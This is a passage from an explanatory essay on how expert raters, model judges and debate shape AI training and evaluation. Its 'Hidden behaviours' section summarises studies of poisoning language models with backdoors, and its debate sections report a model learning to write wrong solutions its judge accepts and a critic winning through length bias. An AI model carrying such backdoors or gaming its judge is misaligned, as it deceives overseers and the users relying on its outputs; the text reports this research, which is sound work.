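| OpenBookQA | 84 | 53% | 12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 70% | 10 |

A small language model, BERT, could often identify who wrote an example. Its scores for identifying the busiest writers were 0.76 to 0.91 out of 1 on CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 on MNLI. Geva and colleagues then trained the model without certain writers' questions and tested it on those questions. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy on questions from five groups of occasional writers was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random questions. Some of these groups had written only about 45 questions, so the individual figures are rough.

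The writers missing from the training data might have written harder questions. To check, the researchers moved a small part of a prolific writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's questions rose by 10 to 20 points in the two skewed datasets and hardly changed in MNLI. The model had apparently been relying on writers' personal habits of wording. MNLI's work was distributed more evenly among writers, but it also had many more examples, which may help explain its better results.

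Current models are far more capable than BERT, and a rater who picks between two answers leaves fewer traces of style than someone who writes a question. The closest parallel to those question writers today is probably the expert who writes prompts and rubrics. Geva and colleagues recommended testing models on material from people who had written none of the training data.

### Shared mistakes

The effective number treats raters as independent, but experts may have learned from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. Suppose n raters judge an item, their errors have the same variance, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. Averaging then reduces the variance to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of its original size. Independent raters would reduce it to 1/m, where m is their number, so the panel is worth

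m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent raters.

| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent raters can't exceed 1/r, however many raters a developer hires. Five raters whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth more than a hundred whose errors correlate at 0.3. If a new guideline raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3, hiring another thousand people who follow it won't make up for the loss.

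The two formulas combine into 1 / [r + (1 − r) Σ pᵢ²], which applies to a tendency that affects all of a rater's work, such as a liking for long answers. At r = 0.3, the 200 raters with the skewed workload are equivalent to 3.1 independent raters. Dividing the work equally would raise that only to 3.3.

Raters whose errors are correlated can still be more accurate as a group than raters whose errors are independent. Suppose three specialists' errors correlate at 0.3, and generalists make independent errors with four times the variance. A developer would need to average eight generalists' answers to match the accuracy of the three specialists' average. Shared training can therefore improve the average answer while making it harder to notice errors the whole profession shares.

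Most recent measurements of r are for model judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different set of ten judges was worth 3.5 independent ones, and finds that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed don't simply explain the shared errors.

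Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on such tasks, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable crowdworkers, so it is weak evidence about physicians or lawyers.

Even a mild bias can have a large effect on a model if all raters share it. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) signed AI-written answers with first names that signalled gender and race, then simulated 60 raters who tended to favour certain names. Given two equally good answers, an average rater would have picked the one with the favoured kind of name about 73 per cent of the time. A model used both kinds equally often before direct preference optimisation, and used the favoured kind 96 per cent of the time afterwards. Individual raters' deviations from the average couldn't carry over in the same way, because nothing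 in the model's input identifies the rater it is answering.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone cannot reveal a leaning that all raters share. The votes show how much more one rater favours long answers than another does, but if every rater favours them equally, the data look the same as if long answers were better. Their method can remove most of a shared leaning, but someone first has to name the favoured feature and decide how often the model's answers should have it.

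*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models can tolerate much random error but will probably learn a systematic shift, and that more data doesn't reliably remove it. In one of its examples, the probability of preferring an answer shifts from 50 to 53 per cent, which gives the answer a reward advantage of 0.12. If reinforcement learning runs to its optimum with a penalty strength β of 0.1, a model that initially chose the answer half the time would choose it 77 per cent of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a similar problem in existing reward models and model judges, which preferred the more structured answer in 89.5 per cent of its tests. It traces such biases partly to patterns in the preference data.

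### Share of the data and influence on the result

A small share of the data can decide a close result. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the leading model on several leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 public votes was enough. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. On MT-bench, where experts compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

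Expert judgement may explain part of that difference, as Huang and colleagues suggest. But MT-bench compared only six models, and a wide gap between first and second place takes more votes to overturn. The study is about rankings. Reward models use the same Bradley–Terry formula but have no first place that could change, so two votes would rarely affect them as visibly.

Raters who supply equal shares of the labels can also have unequal effects on a model. Suppose 100 physicians compare a mild and an urgent reply about back pain, and 60 prefer the mild one. A reward model that fits these labels scores the mild reply higher by log(60/40), or 0.405. Removing one physician who preferred the mild reply reduces this gap by 0.017, while removing one who preferred the urgent reply increases it by 0.025. Each physician supplied 1 per cent of the labels, but one in the minority changed the gap by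 about 50 per cent more than one in the majority.

### Removing a rater and training again

The most direct test of a rater's influence is to remove all of that rater's work, retrain the model and compare the two models' answers. A fair comparison needs several training runs, because training is partly random. It also needs models trained with an equally large random set of items removed, to separate the effect of losing the rater from the effect of having less data.

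In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers removed documents from a model's training data, retrained it, and tested whether it still learned certain facts. Even with nothing removed, a model retrained from a different random starting point learned only about 86 per cent of the facts that the first model had learned. Without this control, a developer could blame a rater for a change that happened by chance.

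Removing every document people had marked as evidence for 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Documents chosen by methods that estimate influence mattered more, and some of those taught the general form of an answer instead of the fact. By analogy, a tax expert's rubrics might change how a model lays out medical advice, and a test of tax questions alone would not detect that change.

A developer would need 360 training runs to test 60 experts individually, with three runs leaving out each expert's data and three leaving out a random set of data for comparison. Removing experts in groups takes fewer runs. When OpenAI held out groups of InstructGPT's raters, its reward models lost little accuracy, perhaps because OpenAI had hired and instructed all the groups in the same way.

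Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, trained separate models on labels from different demographic groups. The raters had predicted whether the average American would want a moderator to treat two comments alike. The models differed significantly by raters' gender, race and age when tested on the same data. But a model trained on one group's labels did not usually predict that group's labels best, so a rater's background poorly predicted the direction of the influence.

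The same researchers compared a model that gave every label equal weight with a combination of models, one for each group, that each had one vote. The combination did significantly better for 9 of 24 demographic subgroups and significantly worse for none. A developer could try the same with schools of medical opinion, so that the school whose raters label the most did not dominate. For their new data, Lerner and colleagues also had every rater label 20 pairs, which makes the effective number of raters equal to the actual number.

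Removing one rater at a time can miss a habit that several raters share. If two cardiologists both favour urgent advice, the model may still favour it when either one is removed. In Kohli's tests, dropping any one of the nine judges changed their combined worth by at most 0.13 of a judge, because the remaining judges made the same mistakes.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions use calculations on the finished model to estimate the effect of removing an item. In the example of the 100 physicians, the estimate is the strength of a label's push divided by the resistance of the other data. The strength is 0.4 for a majority label and 0.6 for a minority label, and the resistance is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. The estimated changes are 0.017 and 0.025, which match the exact changes to three decimal places.

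For a reward model with millions of adjustable numbers, the formula becomes

influence of label i = − ∇L(test set)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

∇ℓᵢ is how the model's loss on label i changes with each of those numbers. H measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain them, and ∇L(test set) converts the result into an effect on a chosen set of test comparisons. A positive value means that giving the label more weight would worsen the model's predictions on the test set. Adding up the values for all of a rater's labels gives an estimate of that rater's influence.

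*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied a compressed version of influence functions to a reward model with 8 billion parameters, to look for labels in Anthropic's 2022 data that favoured length over helpfulness. People who checked the 100 labels scored as most harmful judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. For 100,000 labels, preparation took about 11 hours and the influence calculation 92 seconds, far less computing time than hundreds of training runs would need.

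The result depends on the test set. Min and colleagues used short, helpful answers to find labels that rewarded length. In a test with deliberately altered labels, their method ranked an altered label above an unaltered one about 80 per cent of the time, but only 62 per cent when the test comparisons came from a different dataset. Whoever chooses the test set decides what counts as harm. If senior physicians write it, a rater who disagrees with them will look harmful even when the rater is right.

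The approximation may also become less accurate as models grow, and Min and colleagues could not check it against exact values for models this large. A developer could use it to pick a few raters or groups worth testing by retraining.

### Hidden behaviours and strategic raters

Measures based on shares can miss deliberate manipulation. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few altered documents. About 250 of these were enough, whatever the model's size, to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. One hundred were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, a share that would barely change an effective number.

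The number of altered examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers trained existing models further on example answers. They note that developers often get such examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but researchers have studied this route less. The figure of 250 doesn't transfer directly to expert data, because it would be more than a quarter of Surge's 900 training prompts, and a second expert would probably notice that many odd tasks. A large set of example answers with little review would be more vulnerable. The study did not test rubrics or preference labels. Further training on clean text weakened the hidden behaviour.

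Checking each contributor's work separately may not be enough either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that altered examples with little or no effect on their own could create a backdoor when mixed with ordinary examples of the same kind. The effect needed a minimum number of altered examples and, in most tests, was strongest when they made up an intermediate share of the data.

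This complicates the removal test, because removing an honest rater's work could make the hidden behaviour disappear. The influence then comes from the combination of contributions, so no single rater's score describes it. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and didn't test expert rubrics. Their finding is a reason to test whole datasets as well as individual contributors, but it isn't evidence that expert projects have this problem.

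A rater can also openly exaggerate to shift the average. If five physicians honestly rate how urgent a reply should be as 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the average is 2.8. If the physician who would honestly answer 4 reports 5 instead, the average rises to 3.0, closer to that physician's true rating. The median is 3 in both cases. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad.

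A method that removes every incentive for raters to exaggerate may have to follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. With k raters, it can therefore deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable benefit. Under additional assumptions, a cautious method based on medians leaves only a small incentive to exaggerate, and its results improve with more raters and more data.

These theorems are about simplified reward models and don't show what raters actually do. Most raters don't know whose model they are training or how the developer combines their labels, which makes it difficult to label strategically. Experts may have more reason to try, since a model's advice can affect their profession, and someone writing a rubric has more room to do it than someone choosing between two answers. Carelessness is probably a more common problem than strategic labeling. *Incentivizing High-Quality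 Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a rater's effort as something the company can't observe and has to encourage through the way it structures payments.

### Evidence that individual raters matter little

HealthBench provides the best evidence against single experts steering models. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4 per cent of the variation in marks to which physician gave them. With 186 physicians and an average of about 330 marks each, replacing one physician would hardly change a model's overall score. MNLI and InstructGPT's held-out groups provide similar evidence. When many raters work on similar items, their individual quirks mostly cancel out.

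But the 2.4 per cent measures only differences between physicians, not errors they share. If all 186 were too lenient about missing safety advice to the same degree, the figure would be the same. The physicians were also marking against criteria that already existed, so their consistency is little evidence of how much influence the rubric writers had. The stronger argument for concentrated influence is that physicians share training and guidelines, and that only a few people write the criteria for a topic.

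### What developers would need to publish

Headcounts and lists of credentials can't show whether influence has become more concentrated. Developers would need to release figures like these for each project.

| Figure | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each rater's share of labels, rubrics and reward calculations, by topic | The effective number of raters |
| Individual judgements on items that several raters marked, with a sample checked by experts from outside the pool | How far raters' errors correlate |
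| How many raters also work on other projects or for other developers | Whether different models depend on the same people |
| The guidelines, and how many people wrote them or settled disputes | How much influence lies outside the pool |
| Changes in the model after removing raters or groups, compared with retrained controls | Influence on the model's behaviour |

The outside experts are essential because raters who share a mistake will agree with each other. Some of the other data is already public. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for datasets to include each rater's judgements and notes that HelpSteer2, which first published only averages, has since added them. Ferrara and colleagues describe MultiPref as one of the few public preference datasets that identify, by anonymous label, which rater made each choice.

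Privacy is a fair objection in narrow fields, where a colleague might recognise one of three specialists from a list of judgements. A developer could still publish the effective number of raters for each topic without naming anyone, and let an independent auditor count how many raters work for several companies. Measuring change over time would require the same figures for older models, but the 2022 papers on InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant don't give each rater's share.

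## Making scarce expert time go further

A developer could publish all of these figures and still be short of experts. Suppose it needs 10,000 comparisons of professional work and each takes an hour, roughly as in *GDPval*. Getting one opinion on each comparison would take 10,000 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work for one person and costs $1 million at $100 an hour. If a field has 30 qualified people who can each spare ten hours a week, the work would take 33 weeks. Getting three opinions on each would take almost two years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

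Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't reliably judge unaided. Some methods replace expert labels with cheaper ones, while others help less qualified people or weaker models judge better.

### Training on easy questions

The cheapest substitute for an expert's answer to a hard question may be almost anyone's answer to an easy one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. In one test, a model saw high-school science and mathematics questions with their answers, then had to answer college-level ones. The researchers calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

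share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, on hard data or not at all. If a model scores 50 per cent without training, 60 per cent after training on hard questions and 58 per cent after training on easy ones, the easy questions give 80 per cent of the benefit of the hard ones. In the experiments, this share was usually between 70 and 100 per cent.

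Ten examples were often enough, so the models can hardly have learned college physics from them. More likely, the examples prompted the models to use what they had already learned from their original training text. When hard questions cost twice as much to label, training on easy ones often gave better results for the same budget. Easy questions also worked better when 10 per cent of their labels and 20 per cent of the hard questions' labels were wrong. But very easy questions helped less. On college-level questions, the share recovered fell from 74 per cent with eighth-grade training questions to 57 per cent with third-grade ones.

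Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are less optimistic. They used the results of several thousand models to estimate how hard each question was, divided six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, and trained models on one level at a time. Models generalised best to neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart, models sometimes performed worse than they had without training.

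The two results may be compatible. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that these barely correlate with difficulty for models. A set of questions that are easy for people therefore includes some that are hard for models, which may be why models learn so much from it. Human difficulty matters more to a developer short of experts because it determines who can label a question.

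Both studies needed hard questions with reliable answers to test whether the training had worked. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for unsolved scientific questions, where no amount of human effort produces a reliable label. Even many easy examples, such as simple tax returns, may also fail to teach a model professional judgement, like whether to warn Anna about a deadline she didn't ask about.

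### Many weak labels or a few expert ones

A developer can also buy a mixture of cheap and expensive labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this on common-sense questions and reading comprehension in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. A small model supplied the cheap, weak labels, and the datasets' own answers stood in for expert labels. The researchers assumed that an expert label cost ten times as much as a weak one, and trained a larger model on the weak labels, then on the expert labels.

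| Budget, in expert labels | Share of weak labels in the best mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | All | 60% |
| 65 | All | 70% |
| 257 | About 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | About 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | None | 87% |

With a small budget, weak labels are the only way to get enough examples. Once the model has learned what it can from them, more weak labels add little, and expert labels are worth their higher price. With a large budget, it is best to buy only expert labels. At a budget of 257, the best mixture spends roughly half the money on each kind.

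The exact figures would differ for medicine or law, where weak labels from generalists could do more harm than these. Later expert labels would have to correct any bias the generalists share, such as a preference for confident answers.

Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent on a broad academic exam after training on ten high-quality examples, though OpenAI's earlier training may have made that exam especially easy for it. Needing so few examples would save a great deal of expert time but also concentrate influence, because one person could write them all.

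### Model judges checked against experts

Model judges can mark all 10,000 items cheaply, but they make systematic mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which people mark a small sample and the developer uses their marks to correct the judge's marks on everything else. Suppose a judge approves 80 per cent of a model's answers. On a sample of 500 other answers, it approves 82 per cent and experts approve 70 per cent. The judge's approval rate on the sample is 12 points too high, so the developer subtracts 12 points from the original 80 per cent to get a corrected estimate of 68 per cent.

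The saving depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the experts'. If the correlation between them is ρ and the judge has marked a very large number of answers, then n expert marks are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

expert marks without a judge. A correlation of 0.5 makes each expert mark worth 1.33, and a correlation of 0.7 makes it worth about 2.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it marks can reduce the number of expert marks needed by at most a factor of two. For a new model that may be better than any available judge, the best correction would therefore reduce 10,000 expert marks to 5,000. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The theorem is about measuring a model's average score, so it doesn't limit what a judge can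 contribute to training. It also applies to any other cheap substitute for experts, including crowdworkers.

Without a correction, even an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and marks other models against its own answers. A model that gets those 84 right and four more will match the judge on 96 questions, because the two share 12 wrong answers. A better model that gets the same 84 right and ten more will match it on only 90.

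*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons by an LLM judge, however many, can't on their own separate an answer's quality from the judge's taste in presentation. Human votes likewise can't reveal a leaning that all the raters share. Developers can test a judge for such a bias with a few trusted labels, but they have to repeat the test for each judge, feature and type of task.

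Trusted labels can also make poor judges useful. If the labels show that a judge is wrong about 80 per cent of pairs, the developer can reverse its choices and get 80 per cent right. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared keeping a whole panel of model judges with keeping only the most accurate ones, after correcting both with labelled data. The whole panel made better predictions on all four benchmarks. Weak judges help only if their errors are predictable and they add information the other judges don't.

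Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, points out that an LLM judge's prediction can be uncertain because experts disagree about an item or because the judge has too little information about how they would rate it. Expert labels can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. When experts can mark only a few items, giving them the ones on which the judge is least certain may therefore spend their time on disagreements that labels can't resolve.

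Suppose a judge predicts that 60 per cent of physicians would prefer the milder advice on each of two medical questions. Lail's method gives each prediction a weight, say that of five physicians' votes. No physician has labelled the first question, while ten have labelled the second and split 6 to 4 in favour of the milder advice. The best estimate is 60 per cent for both, so a rule based on the predicted split would give them equal priority. But one more vote for the milder advice would raise the estimate to 67 per cent for the first question and only 62.5 per cent for the second, so a physician's time is better spent on the first.

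Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people. Choosing a tenth of the items this way removed 83 per cent more error than choosing those with the most uncertain predictions. Choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well and requires no model of uncertainty. The judge's stated confidence was useless. In a separate test with loaded dice, its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the judge had no information about a die, and 15 when a description let it predict the rolls almost exactly.

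### Rubrics written by the judge

Experts save time by writing one rubric for many answers, and would save more if the model judging the answers could write its own. *RubricBench* tests this on 1,147 pairs of answers. Seven models each judged the pairs with no rubric, with their own rubric, and with a human-written one. The results for four of the models follow.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
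|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

When the judge used a rubric it had written itself instead of the human one, its performance fell by 22 to 28 percentage points. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The judge's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3 per cent.

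More computing didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent when it sampled 32 rubrics for each question instead of four. But Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75 to 85 per cent when it was given eight human-written criteria instead of two.

The gap is probably smaller on everyday questions. The researchers looked for difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which explains why some judges did worse than chance. The newest models may also write better rubrics than the models tested. For the human rubrics, two people wrote criteria independently, and a senior reviewer merged them and kept only those based on consensus. That makes the rubrics more reliable, but it removes any requirement that only one of the two thought of, even if it was right.

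### Non-experts with AI help

A developer that wants to use less qualified judges needs to know whether the help it gives them works. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe a test called sandwiching, in which a weaker group of people uses a model to try to match a stronger group's performance. The name refers to the model's position between people it can help and people who can check the result.

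For example, bookkeepers could judge 500 answers to tax questions, first alone and then with a model's help, and the developer could compare their verdicts with tax accountants'. If the bookkeepers match the accountants 60 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with help, while accountants match each other 90 per cent of the time, the help has closed half the gap. The accountants spend 500 hours on the test instead of 10,000 on the full set, but the developer has to assume that the help works as well on the other 9,500 answers.

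The simplest kind of help is a critique, where one model answers a question, another looks for mistakes, and the judge reads the answer and the critique before deciding. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

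In a debate, the model that gave the answer can reply to its critic, or two models can defend opposite answers over several rounds. The idea, which dates from 2018, is that a lie should be easier to refute than to defend. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer. This resembles ordinary RLHF, where a rater sees a persuasive answer and nobody argues against it.

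Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate would give a weaker model better information for rewarding a stronger one. The stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with each solution. The weaker model acted as the judge and decided whether the solution was correct. Its score counted performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with a single adviser for three of the five pairs of models, and had no significant effect for the other two.

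Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often accepted the critic's objections without testing them. Where debate worked, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions, the mistake that does most harm in training. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The evidence comes from only five pairs, so these conditions are a promising hypothesis. Checking a critic's claim may also be much harder in law than in programming, where the judge can work through the code with a specific input.

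### Can debate help people?

Two experiments tested debate with people who weren't experts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single adviser, which argued for the correct answer half the time. All the advisers could cite sources.

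In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, then chose again after an exchange with copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or between them.

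| Experiment | Form of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. The averages don't show how persuasive a mistaken adviser can be. In the COVID-19 experiment, when people began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 per cent still had the right answer at the end. Debate also helped sceptical and mainstream judges by about 7 points each.

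The larger gain in the 2026 experiment is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The improvement was statistically significant, but if 92 people guessed by tossing a coin, 53 or more would be right about 9 per cent of the time. The debate group also started well below the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve.

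Debate would save much more time if one debate taught people to judge other questions on the same topic. To test this, Carro and colleagues had some people read one debate and then answer a related question. These people were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance (the plausible range was 49 to 67 per cent). The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, but the experiment was too small to show it.

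Combining several people's answers after a debate worked better. Majority votes were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3 per cent. Group discussion added nothing. People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right, unlike that of Lail's model judge. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they were only 28 per cent of the judges. A developer who accepted their verdicts and sent everything else to experts would save about 2,800 of the 10,000 expert hours, but one in four of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

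The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes each, so 10,000 of them would take roughly 1,800 hours. That would cost far less than 10,000 expert hours, but 70 per cent accuracy isn't enough for medical advice. Neither experiment compared its judges with unaided experts, so they don't show how much of an expert's ability debate can replace.

Weaker models benefited less reliably. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent as a judge of the 2026 debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop was not statistically significant. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a question, a copy in the minority gave up a correct answer 26 per cent of the time but a wrong one only 18 per cent. In panels of different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. The models in these panels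 also had different personas, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models or of personas helped.

### Debate during training

A judge that assesses a model's current answers well may fail once the model has been trained on its rewards. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with mathematics problems. In one run, they trained a Gemini model on rewards from a judge, a weaker Gemini model that read only the solutions. The first model's accuracy began to fall as its rewards rose, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In a second run, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer when it read the criticism before deciding.

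Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. Training on an automatic check of the final answer reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without debate and training on the check. The more useful result is that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. A method whose accuracy peaks and then declines is dangerous, even if the peak is high, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

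The critic could mislead the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, but it could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers needed questions with known answers to discover both the bias and the fix.

### What debate theory assumes about the judge

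In theory, debate could let people check work far too large to read in full. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the other chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. This fails if the second debater can tell that something is wrong but can't find the mistake.

Suppose the first debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. To support the claim, it divides the numbers that could be the smallest factor into a thousand ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of these thousand assertions is false. The other debater can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but may have no practical way to find the range with the factor. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses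 prime numbers as its example.

In that paper's prover-estimator protocol, the second debater estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of having to find the false part. The first debater must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither debater can tell which part is false, the first can't reliably exploit the estimates. The protocol works only for arguments that can tolerate small errors in these estimates, and its guarantee holds on average over many questions.

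*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a simpler successor. It covers the same kind of arguments, but its guarantee holds for every individual question. In one example, an AI agent defends a claim in its research by arguing that most published papers on the subject, two thirds by its count, are correct and support the claim. If the true share is no more than half, the agent must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks at random from the papers the agent cites will therefore find one that is incorrect or doesn't support the claim at least a quarter of the time (1/6 divided by 2/3).

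If the agent instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake could overturn its conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The new protocol lets the opponent object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the agent loses if the objection is correct.

Checking one claim in a paper may raise further claims. If each claim raises 99 more, a complete check three levels deep would cover about 970,000 claims at the lowest level. If the opponent has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each level, it will reach a false claim at the bottom in one run out of 64, so about 290 runs would expose a false argument 99 per cent of the time. Each run ends with one human judgement that should be much easier than assessing the whole paper. Even so, 290 judgements would take a lot of expert time for one claim.

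Both protocols model the human judge as an oracle and assume that the judge's answers to the simplest questions are correct. They use those answers to reach a conclusion about a large piece of work. Requiring arguments to tolerate small errors gives some protection against a judge's occasional slips, but much less against mistakes that judges share. In the example with two thirds of the papers, errors about one paper in six could reverse the conclusion, and a panel that wrongly trusts a popular statistical method could easily make that many.

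### When help widens the pool

Experts' mistakes can affect a method when developers use the experts' answers to correct or test it. If the share of answers that experts approve in a calibration sample is 5 percentage points too low, the corrected score will also be 5 points too low. Having the model judge mark another million answers will make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth. In a sandwiching test, if the accountants are wrong about 50 of the 500 questions, bookkeepers who get every question right will score 90 per cent, while those whose AI assistant has learned the accountants' mistakes could score 100.

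The debate experiments avoid this problem to different degrees. Elasky et al. and Kenton et al. used problems whose answers a computer can check. Rahman et al. used claims that experts had compared with journal articles. Carro et al. wrote their own statements and had no domain experts verify them, so a few of the judges' apparent errors could be mistakes by the researchers.

Tests that depend on a particular panel are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess models on European executives' decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Newer models become harder to add as the organisers lose access to the original experts.

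A developer can use the time it saves to consult more experts. If a method needs expert answers to only 500 items, 10,000 hours is enough for 20 one-hour opinions on each. By the earlier formula, 20 experts whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones, but at 0.1 they are equivalent to almost seven, so it would help to choose people with different training and employers. If the developer instead keeps the saving and relies on two experts, its system will be cheaper but will depend on fewer people than before.

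Assistance lets more people judge answers competently, as long as they can check it. Suppose a critic points out that an answer to Anna doesn't mention when she stops qualifying for the tax break. A bookkeeper who couldn't have spotted the omission can look up the rule, count the months and confirm that the date matters. The bookkeeper could also catch a mistake by the critic, even if the experts who trained it had made the same mistake.

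The bookkeeper can't, however, use the tax code to check the critic's claim that a good adviser would have raised the matter without being asked. The critic may have learned that from one vendor's rubrics. If a hundred bookkeepers accepted the criticism, they would add a hundred labels but no independent opinions. The same would be true if they all relied on a critic that had overlooked the deadline.

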